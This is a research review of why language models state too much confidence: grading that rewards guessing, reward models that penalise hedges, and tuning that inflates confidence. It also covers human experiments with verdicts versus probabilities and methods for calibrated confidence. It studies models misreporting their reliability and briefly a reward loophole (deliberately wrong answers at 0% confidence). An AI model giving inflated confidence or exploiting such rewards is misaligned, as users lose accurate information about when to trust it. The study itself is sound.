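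These results are compatible. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it contained information about which answers were right. A separate mechanism could still raise all its confidence scores, which would hurt calibration and leave discrimination mostly intact. The selected cases are unusual, however, so they can't show how much of a model's everyday overconfidence comes from this mechanism.

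### Words, abstention and numbers

How much of a model's doubt appears in its output also depends on the form of the answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which logic determines whether certainty is justified. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box, not that it "is". The table shows how often the model wrongly expressed certainty in 300 stories of this kind.

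| How the model could express doubt | False certainty |
|---|---|
| Wording, such as "might" | 14% |
| Answering "I don't know" | 27% |
| A confidence score from 1 to 5, with anything below 5 counted as doubt | 80% |

Part of this difference may come from the instructions. The abstention prompt explained when to answer "I don't know", while the numerical prompt asked only how confident the model was about the answer to the yes/no question. A model could reasonably give a 5 if it was certain that the story didn't settle the question.

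The researchers also split the model's activity into *features*, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Answers that expressed certainty relied on a broad set of features that were active in all the stories, while answers that expressed doubt relied on a small, separate set. Suppressing 20 of the doubt features made the model sound certain in every story where it had correctly expressed doubt, but suppressing 20 certainty features had no effect on the answers that expressed certainty. This suggests that certainty is the model's default and that doubt has to override it. Similarly, in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, later layers had to reverse an earlier preference for answering.

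Strengthening the same doubt features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical scores. In those 241 cases, the model had given the score of 5 an average probability of 95%. A signal strong enough to change "is" to "might" can therefore have almost no effect on a numerical score. The study covers one small model with its reasoning mode off, so larger models that reason may behave differently.

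These studies suggest that models have graded internal signals and that wording, numbers and abstention each convey only part of them. But the signals are often only moderately accurate, so reporting them perfectly would not make a model well informed.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Models may leave out doubt because developers choose and train them using tests that give no credit for expressing it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong.

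Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 questions on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about ten more right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. Because wrong answers lose no points, a guess can never lower the score, however unlikely it is to be right. The table compares this scoring rule with one that subtracts a point for each error. The last two rows use percentages from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) for two real models on SimpleQA, a factual test.

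| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score for right answers only | Score minus one point per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model (invented) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model (invented) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

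Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing, the model should, by the decision-threshold formula, answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% for a 1-point penalty, 75% for a 3-point penalty, and 90% for a 9-point penalty.

The argument explains coarse reporting better than overconfidence, because it shows why a model would give its best guess instead of abstaining but not why it would then claim to be 95% sure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward based only on whether the answer is right doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. A model could guess a birthday and add that its chance of being right was 1 in 365 without reducing its reward.

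The argument also doesn't show that incentives caused any particular model's behaviour. In an experiment reported in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, four leading models answered SimpleQA questions with and without an explanation of how the grader would treat errors and abstentions. A perfect score was 1, and a model that never answered would score 0. With a penalty of one point per error, the explanation raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Some of the guessing therefore seems to depend on whether models are told how errors are scored.

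But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered, even though they had been told the rule. An incentive to guess can't explain this, because the scoring now penalized wrong guesses. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or did not apply the rule properly.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Many developers also train chat models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

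Two studies from 2024 found that reward models penalised expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with an expression of certainty such as "I'm certain that", and −1.86 to statements with a hedge such as "I think". The people whose preferences the researchers examined didn't favour expressions of certainty either, but they tended to reject hedged answers. Training on these scores therefore encourages a model to give a verdict without its degree of confidence.

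*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence scores. When identical answers were given either a high or a low score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-score version, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer itself. Unlike grading for correctness alone, this kind of reward would directly encourage inflated confidence scores.

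### Before and after instruction tuning

If training makes models sound surer, a tuned model should state higher confidence than its base version. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three such pairs on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, by an average of 25 points, while accuracy rose by an average of 2.5. The table shows five of these comparisons.

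| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science | 82.2% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.6% | 59.7% | 84.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 57.4% | 69.2% | 47.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 85.2% | 82.5% | 27.4% | 39.0% |

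Tuning significantly improved accuracy in four of the nine comparisons and significantly reduced it in one. Confidence tended to rise more where accuracy did, but it rose much more than accuracy in every comparison. On school science questions, Llama's stated confidence rose by 41 points while its accuracy didn't change.

Higher confidence can bring a model closer to its actual accuracy. The base version of Llama was far too cautious about the science questions, while the tuned version was only 8 points too confident. After tuning, the calibration error of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons, but that of token probabilities rose in all nine, in one case from 1.2 to 22.3 points. Cruz and colleagues found a similar split when they had base and tuned models predict people's incomes. Tuning therefore seems to make the probabilities a model assigns to the options more extreme,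 but its effect on the accuracy of stated confidence depends on how cautious or overconfident the base model was.

### Habit, reward or commitment?

Three explanations for false certainty remain plausible, and each leads to a prediction that the others don't. Models may copy the way people write about confidence, training may reward them for sounding decisive, or models may commit to one line of reasoning and then rate only that.

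| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Copied habits | Changing the confidence phrases and numbers in the training text changes what the model states, even if the rewards stay the same |
| Rewards for decisiveness | Two copies of a model trained on the same text differ in confidence if only one had a reward that penalised doubt |
| Commitment to one line of reasoning | The same model is less overconfident when it rates its chances before solving a problem, or after working through several solutions |

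*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for copying. It estimated which training examples most influenced a model's statements of confidence. For OLMo2-13B, these were often general expressions of confidence that shared no words with the question. Copying would also explain why Dai and Wang's models kept giving multiples of five on a scale from 3 to 38. It explains high confidence less well. The base Llama model had been trained on a vast amount of human text, yet its stated confidence averaged under 50%, though it may have misinterpreted the request. The copying experiment in Gemma also shows that stated confidence partly depends on the particular answer. A firmer test would be to retrain the model without the influential examples.

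The evidence for an effect of rewards is stronger, at least for wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while base models and models that had only gone through instruction tuning used more hedges. This points to the reward stage, although the models may have differed in other ways. For numerical confidence, researchers have shown that reward models give higher scores to high stated confidence and that tuned models state it, but Proskurina and colleagues compared models only before and after tuning, so their results can't separate the effect of rewards from that of the example conversations that developers also use.

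Miao and Ungar tested commitment by asking models to rate their confidence either without solving the problem or in the same response as the solution. They compared the direction between average activations for high and low confidence with the direction between those for high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell to −0.63 when it also solved the problem. These extremes come from different layers, so the contrast at any one layer may be smaller. The before-and-after comparison in *Beyond Calibration* gave mixed results.

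A model's commitment to its written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues measured a preference for answering that was present before the model had written a word, and Mazzaccara and colleagues found false certainty with reasoning switched off. Reasoning may add to existing certainty, as it did when judges' scores narrowed after they wrote an explanation.

Copied habits may explain the round numbers, rewards may explain the missing hedges and much of the high confidence, and written reasoning may explain why verdict tokens have a probability near 1. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could train copies of one base model that differ only in their example conversations or their rewards, then ask each copy for its confidence before and after reasoning, which none of these studies did.

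## Experiments with people who receive verdicts or probabilities

Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if people make better decisions with it than with a verdict. Intelligence agencies debated this long before language models existed. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, yet they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

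Critics of numerical probabilities answer that a percentage would have implied false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

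One reply to Lowenthal is that the difference matters to anyone whose decision threshold lies between 60% and 70%. This holds only if analysts can tell a 60% case from a 70% case.

### How much detail forecasts contain

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

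The researchers divided the probability scale into the categories that intelligence analysts use, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. Phrases such as "we judge" indicate only whether a claim is probably true, which gives two categories, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. Official word lists, which run from "remote" to "almost certain", give seven. One list divides the scale equally, while the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 list has narrower categories at the ends.

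If a forecaster gives an event a 95% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.0025. With three categories, the 95% becomes 83% and the score rises to 0.028; with two, it becomes 75% and the score rises to 0.0625. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score across the questions.

| | Seven categories (2015 list) | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
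| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because their numbers contained the most information. But the largest percentage losses exaggerate the harm, because superforecasters' errors were so small before rounding. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, rounding to 25% multiplies the error score by more than 150, although the forecast is still on the right side of 50%. With two categories, the median loss for superforecasters was 142%, about a quarter of their average loss.

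The results are strong evidence against using only two or three categories and much weaker evidence against using seven. With the 2015 list, forecasters as a whole lost less than 1%. In the most extreme of the seven equal categories, rounding improved their median score by 0.5%, which suggests that some of the detail near 0 and 100% reflected overconfidence.

However, the calculation assumes that the reader knows the midpoint of each category. Kennedy did not know what "a fair chance" meant, and that kind of uncertainty loses information in addition to what rounding loses. A better word list can reduce this additional loss. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood word lists better when the lists were based on evidence of how people interpret the words than when they were the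 official lists.

Using finer distinctions didn't seem to require unusual mathematical ability. Friedman, Baker and colleagues estimated the smallest number of categories into which each forecaster's probabilities could be rounded without detectably reducing accuracy. The average for superforecasters was about 11. Forecasters who had received an hour of training or worked in a team needed more categories than others, but education and numeracy made no clear difference. The forecasters tended to give round numbers, as language models do. About half of their forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five.

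### Does answering in numbers make people overconfident?

Everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, so the study can't show whether they would have judged differently if they had answered in words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, had tested this with 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online. Each person answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half used percentages and half used seven verbal categories, and the researchers made the two sets of answers equally coarse before scoring them.

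Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and for online participants the difference was 11%. Numbers led people to give more extreme answers. Officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers, compared with 19 when they used words. This may be because a person who is fairly sure starts from 100% and comes down only to 95% or 90%, while "very likely" also covers lower probabilities.

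The size of this effect depends on what probability each phrase is taken to mean. If an official uses "almost certain" only for near-certainty, "very likely" may mean a higher probability than the researchers assumed. When the researchers used an earlier survey of how people interpret such phrases, the gap for officials fell from 14% to 6%.

The researchers also report that the harm was mostly among the least accurate officials, because the gap fell to 5% when they left out the worst quarter. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if numbers made everyone slightly worse, more of the people who used them would be in the worst quarter, so leaving it out would narrow the gap.

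People can be overconfident whether they express their judgments in words or numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

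Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers, but the officials who read the explanation still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

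These results limit what the tournament can show about precision in general. When a forecast of 90% is calibrated, rounding it to 75% raises the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.113. When claims given 90% are true only 57% of the time, as in Friedman's survey, the same rounding lowers the score from 0.354 to 0.278. Coarse categories can therefore help an overconfident source by moving its answers closer to 50%. Rounding would also improve the score of a language model that states 100% and is right 79% of the time, from 0.21 to about 0.17. Recalibrating the numbers would be better, because it would correct the overconfidence without discarding differences between claims.

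### How decision-makers respond to numbers

A percentage might also make an adviser's guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this by asking people whether they supported a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid to local forces in fictional scenarios. For example, one group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, while another read that there was a 65% chance.

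Among the online participants, numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Among the 208 officials, the average drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance. A second group of 199 officials saw only the hostage case. In that group, numbers lowered support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from one scenario.

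That scenario may show why numbers can matter. Readers in the numerical group were told of a 65% chance that the hostages were at the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance that soldiers could bring them out alive. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" sound more encouraging, and readers can't multiply them. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they point out that greater caution isn't always better.

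### Clinicians with and without a recommendation

Officials in these studies received estimates from human analysts. When the advice comes from an AI, people's responses may also depend on how much they trust the tool. The three AI experiments below used real or simulated statistical prediction tools, not language models. Their results may not apply to chatbots, which can give fluent reasons for their answers and respond to objections.

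In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues asked 35 clinicians to decide quickly whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In others, a display collected the important findings as a recorded voice read them out. In a third set, the same display added a recommendation and a risk prediction after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI using the output of existing statistical risk models and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

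The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the full display, which included recommendations, as with no AI support. The display without recommendations had no clear effect. In the direct comparison between the two displays, the odds were 1.44 times as high with recommendations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 2.14, so the result doesn't establish that the recommendations made the difference.

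The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Some clinicians chose their final answer while the voice was still speaking, when the two displays looked the same. Of these answers, 64% were right with the full display and 55% with the display that never gave a recommendation. Part of the gap may arise because clinicians who later changed a wrong answer were not counted in the full-display group, but chance or differences between the cases may also have contributed.

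The clinicians seemed more attached to their own first answers than to the tool's advice. When their first answer was wrong and they then saw a correct recommendation, they changed to the right answer in 15 cases and kept the wrong one in 51. When their first answer was right and they then saw a wrong recommendation, they kept their answer in 29 cases and changed it in 2.

In about a third of decisions with the full display, clinicians moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. A system that waits for all the evidence may give better advice, but in an emergency that advice can come too late.

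### Positive and negative results

A verdict can also mislead when "yes" and "no" are not equally reliable. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) studied this with 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated its probability, and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again.

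Some physicians received the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, while others received the result of a hypothetical machine-learning tool that used patients' records to predict a laboratory test result. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

With those error rates, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If a physician starts at 50%, Bayes' rule says a positive result should raise the probability by 17 points, to 67%, and a negative result should lower it by 25 points, to 25%. Physicians accounted for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI tool, they responded about correctly to positive results but too weakly to negative ones, as if both were equally informative. In the example, a negative result would then lower the probability only to about 33%. Physicians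 were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, which could mean more unnecessary treatment.

The dipstick changed the physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 points, and the AI result changed them by 41% less. About a third of the physicians in the AI group largely ignored the tool, compared with 7% who ignored the dipstick.

The two-word format can't be the whole explanation, because the dipstick result was also either "positive" or "negative". Physicians know from training and experience how far to trust a negative dipstick, but they had no such experience with the AI tool. A categorical verdict seems to work better when its users have learned how reliable each answer is. People who ask a language model many different questions have little chance to learn this, because the reliability of a "no" can change from one question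 to the next.

Physicians also had trouble combining results. In a second part of the experiment, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Some learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick, so the second result added little or nothing. These physicians still changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent. Replacing the verdict with a probability would not fix this by itself, since a reader could still count the same evidence twice.

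### The case for each display

Neither medical experiment compared a verdict alone with a probability alone. Mastrianni and colleagues showed the recommendation and the risk prediction together, and Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich used binary results for both the tool and the dipstick. The experiments still show problems with each kind of display.

Some people find a probability hard to act on. In interviews before the trauma experiment, one physician asked about a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich chose a two-valued result partly because Agarwal and colleagues had found that intermediate AI risk scores can make decisions worse. Theoretical work leaves out this problem because it assumes that people use the number correctly.

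But a recommendation has someone else's decision threshold built in. The Danish tool's error rates implied a fairly low threshold, which would not suit a physician who worries more about antibiotic resistance. One surgeon in the trauma experiment similarly objected that many such decisions depend on values, not data.

Recommendations can also be hard to refuse. Clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about the legal consequences of overriding a future system, and a surgical resident said that junior doctors might be afraid to contradict it. In the experiment itself, however, clinicians often ignored the advice.

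Numbers can anchor people too. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants saw an AI prediction at the start of a task. They were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Asking people to decide before they see the advice can reduce anchoring, but such methods also make people less willing to accept correct advice.

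People may also learn less when a system gives them the answer. In another experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people making decisions about nutrition learned more when they received only AI explanations than when they had no AI support. When they received a recommendation after deciding, they learned nothing extra. This may not matter for a one-off decision, but a trainee who will later have to work alone has a reason to prefer the evidence to the verdict.

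Of 19 physicians who answered a survey before the trauma experiment, 17 wanted the system to recommend a treatment and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need it, so most wanted both. Giving both lets a hurried reader follow the recommendation and lets someone with unusual priorities use the probability to decide differently. But physicians may not make better decisions with the display they prefer.

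### From written cases to practice

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of invented or simplified cases, because they let researchers change one feature and keep everything else the same. In the Danish study, a fair comparison required the AI tool and the dipstick to be equally accurate, which no real clinic could guarantee.

Physicians who prescribed more antibiotics in the Danish vignettes also tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to similar patients. This suggests that their answers were not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they would treat a real AI tool the same way. The researchers asked them to assume that the tool was clinically approved. In practice, they would see it succeed and fail over months, hear what colleagues thought of it, and bear responsibility for the results. They might come to trust negative results more, or stop looking at the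 tool.

A field experiment in university admissions avoids some of these limits because the decisions were real. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10. Models trained on the university's past admissions produced the scores by estimating each applicant's chance of admission.

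The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. They randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, so officers might see a 5 or a 7 for the same applicant. Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully increase the applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

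This is reassuring for applicants who happened to get the lower score, but it has several possible explanations. The officers may have weighed the score sensibly against essays and recommendation letters, or they may have paid it little attention. The university introduced the scores as a rough guide to which applications to read early or more carefully, and did not use them to accept or reject anyone. The models also predicted the university's own past decisions, so experienced officers may have learned little from them. The experiment compared one score with another, so it can't show whether having a score at all changed decisions, or whether a label such as "recommend admission" would have had more influence.

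Judges do sometimes respond to risk scores. According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, although they used the scores less over time. Albright studied a reform in Kentucky that turned risk scores into a recommended default for bail. Judges more often overrode the default and set harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A verdict that is the same for everyone with the same score can still lead to unequal treatment if officials can override it.

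A more direct test would show the same AI estimate to some professionals as a verdict and to others as a probability during their ordinary work. Researchers would also need to track outcomes for the patients or applicants, because a display that changes more decisions does not necessarily improve them.

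## Tests of ways to obtain graded judgements

How a developer can get a probability good enough to show people depends on their access to the model. Anyone with a chat window can repeat a question or interpret the model's hedges. Measuring the probability of a whole phrase requires token probabilities, and training and steering require the model itself. With any of these methods, a developer can add a rule for when the estimate justifies a single answer.

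### Asking several times

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes a method that samples many chains of reasoning for a problem and keeps the most common final answer. On school maths problems, the share of samples that agreed with that answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so a developer can use this share as a rough confidence score.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared agreement between samples with stated confidence in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also tested the average of the two. If two samples give the same answer with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, agreement is 100% and the mean stated confidence is 85%, so the combined score is 92.5%. If the samples disagree and the software picks the answer with 90% stated confidence, agreement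 is 50% and the combined score is 70%. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC).

| | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, eight samples | Agreement, eight samples | Combined, two samples | Combined, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
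| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, two samples with the combined score did better than eight with either signal alone. This is probably because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many ties that stated confidence can break. Even two samples double the computation, since each requires a full chain of reasoning. The scores were also less useful in some subjects, such as law, where the combined score from two samples had an AUROC of only 0.654. The study did not test calibration, so a score of 92.5% may not mean a 92.5% chance of being right.

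### Why repeated agreement can be wrong

Agreement between samples measures how often a model gives an answer, and a model can give a wrong answer very consistently. If it repeats a popular misconception 95% of the time, eight samples will all repeat it about two times in three. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if 15 random samples and the greedy answer all have the same meaning and are wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a test in which a common measure of variation in meaning had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors, slightly worse than chance, and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples.

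Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike by running the same Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if the wrong answers are 3, 3, 3 and 7, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%. Thinking raised this chance in all ten combinations of model size and test set, by a median of 13 percentage points. When Althoubi included only problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode, thinking still raised the chance in all nine combinations with enough data.

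Thinking also prevented many errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Taking the most common answer was therefore still useful, but the remaining errors were harder to detect from disagreement among the answers.

Another problem is that agreement among repeated verdicts doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If the evidence makes the supplement claim 60% likely, a model that weighs it correctly could answer "True" ten times out of ten, because "True" is the better label every time. Asking for a probability each time and averaging the results avoids this problem.

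### Turning hedges into numbers

Software can also estimate confidence from the wording of a single answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick assigned probabilities to hedged statements and ranked the hedges sensibly, with "almost certain" above "unlikely", though assigning the right probability to each phrase is harder.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate the confidence expressed in 10,000 model-written answers from 0 to 100, with five raters per answer. They then trained a small program to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 prompted to do the same. The program could process a standard set of factual questions in about a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes. However, the program's training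 and test ratings came from the same survey, and the researchers tested it only on answers with at least three ratings near the average for their confidence level, which excluded many phrases that people interpret differently.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) collects up to 180 model ratings for each phrase and fits a distribution to them, so an ambiguous phrase gets a wide range instead of one number.

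Even a perfect conversion would not make the original hedge accurate. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to hedge if it was unsure, its hedges had a calibration error of 0.21 on one set of factual questions, compared with 0.32 for the confidence levels it stated as numbers. But the hedges were worse at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.74 for the numbers. On a harder set, the numbers were slightly better calibrated and the two were equally good at ranking answers.

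### Probabilities of whole phrases

A model can express the same judgement in several ways, so the probability of any one phrase may understate its support for that judgement. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes adding up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. The developer first lists the possible conclusions and the phrases that could express each. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

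For example, if "urgent review" has a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%, the conclusion "urgent" gets their sum, 60%. Rewording the prompt might change the two probabilities to 20% and 40%, but the sum would still be 60%. The developer then compares such sums with the right answers on separate cases and fits a correction.

Dixon compared phrase probabilities with probabilities that the same model wrote out, using 200 short market reports based on Federal Reserve data. The model had to decide whether each report favoured taking risks in shares, favoured avoiding them, was mixed or gave too little information. Phrase probabilities led to the reference answer in 88.5% of cases and written probabilities in 81.5%, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13).

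The phrase probabilities also had a Brier score 0.144 lower and a log loss 0.788 lower. *Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so it penalises confident errors heavily. The reference answers came from a manual audit of what each report supported rather than from later market movements, so the test did not measure forecasting skill.

Raw phrase probabilities can still be misleading. In a second experiment, Dixon used simulated cases with known correct probabilities. The uncertainty in the raw phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the correct uncertainty, but the correlation rose to 0.74 after Dixon learned a correction from 240 cases.

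The estimates also depended on the order of the prompt's parts. For the two models tested, 94% and 100% of estimates stayed within a preset margin after ordinary paraphrasing, but only 71% and 81% did when the evidence came before the definitions of the possible conclusions. A developer who rearranges a prompt should therefore recheck the correction. Asking the same question repeatedly would have helped little, since variation between repeats accounted for less than 2% of the error.

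Phrase probabilities aren't always better than written ones. In the income study by Cruz and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's written numbers were much better calibrated than its raw token probabilities.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer who can train the model can reward it for stating its real chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) starts with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a Brier penalty. A model that states confidence q receives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

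Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best to state the true probability as its confidence. Its average score is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance scores at most 0.09 on average.

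Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would create a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero.

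Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, but removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared their method with ordinary training and with a second model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. They also tested all three on six other question sets.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
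|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Training with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's confidence was no more informative than stating 100% every time. The Brier penalty fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy. With training on maths instead, the penalty lowered the calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model had the same error and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

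Answers averaged 249 tokens with this method, compared with 92 after ordinary training, because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model was still overconfident and sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

When answers were combined by voting, giving more weight to those in which the trained model was more confident produced higher average accuracy than counting every answer equally. By contrast, Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, test set and off-the-shelf model, and none was significantly better than an equal vote. Confidence may therefore have to be trained before it is worth using as a weight.

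### When the model rarely states low confidence

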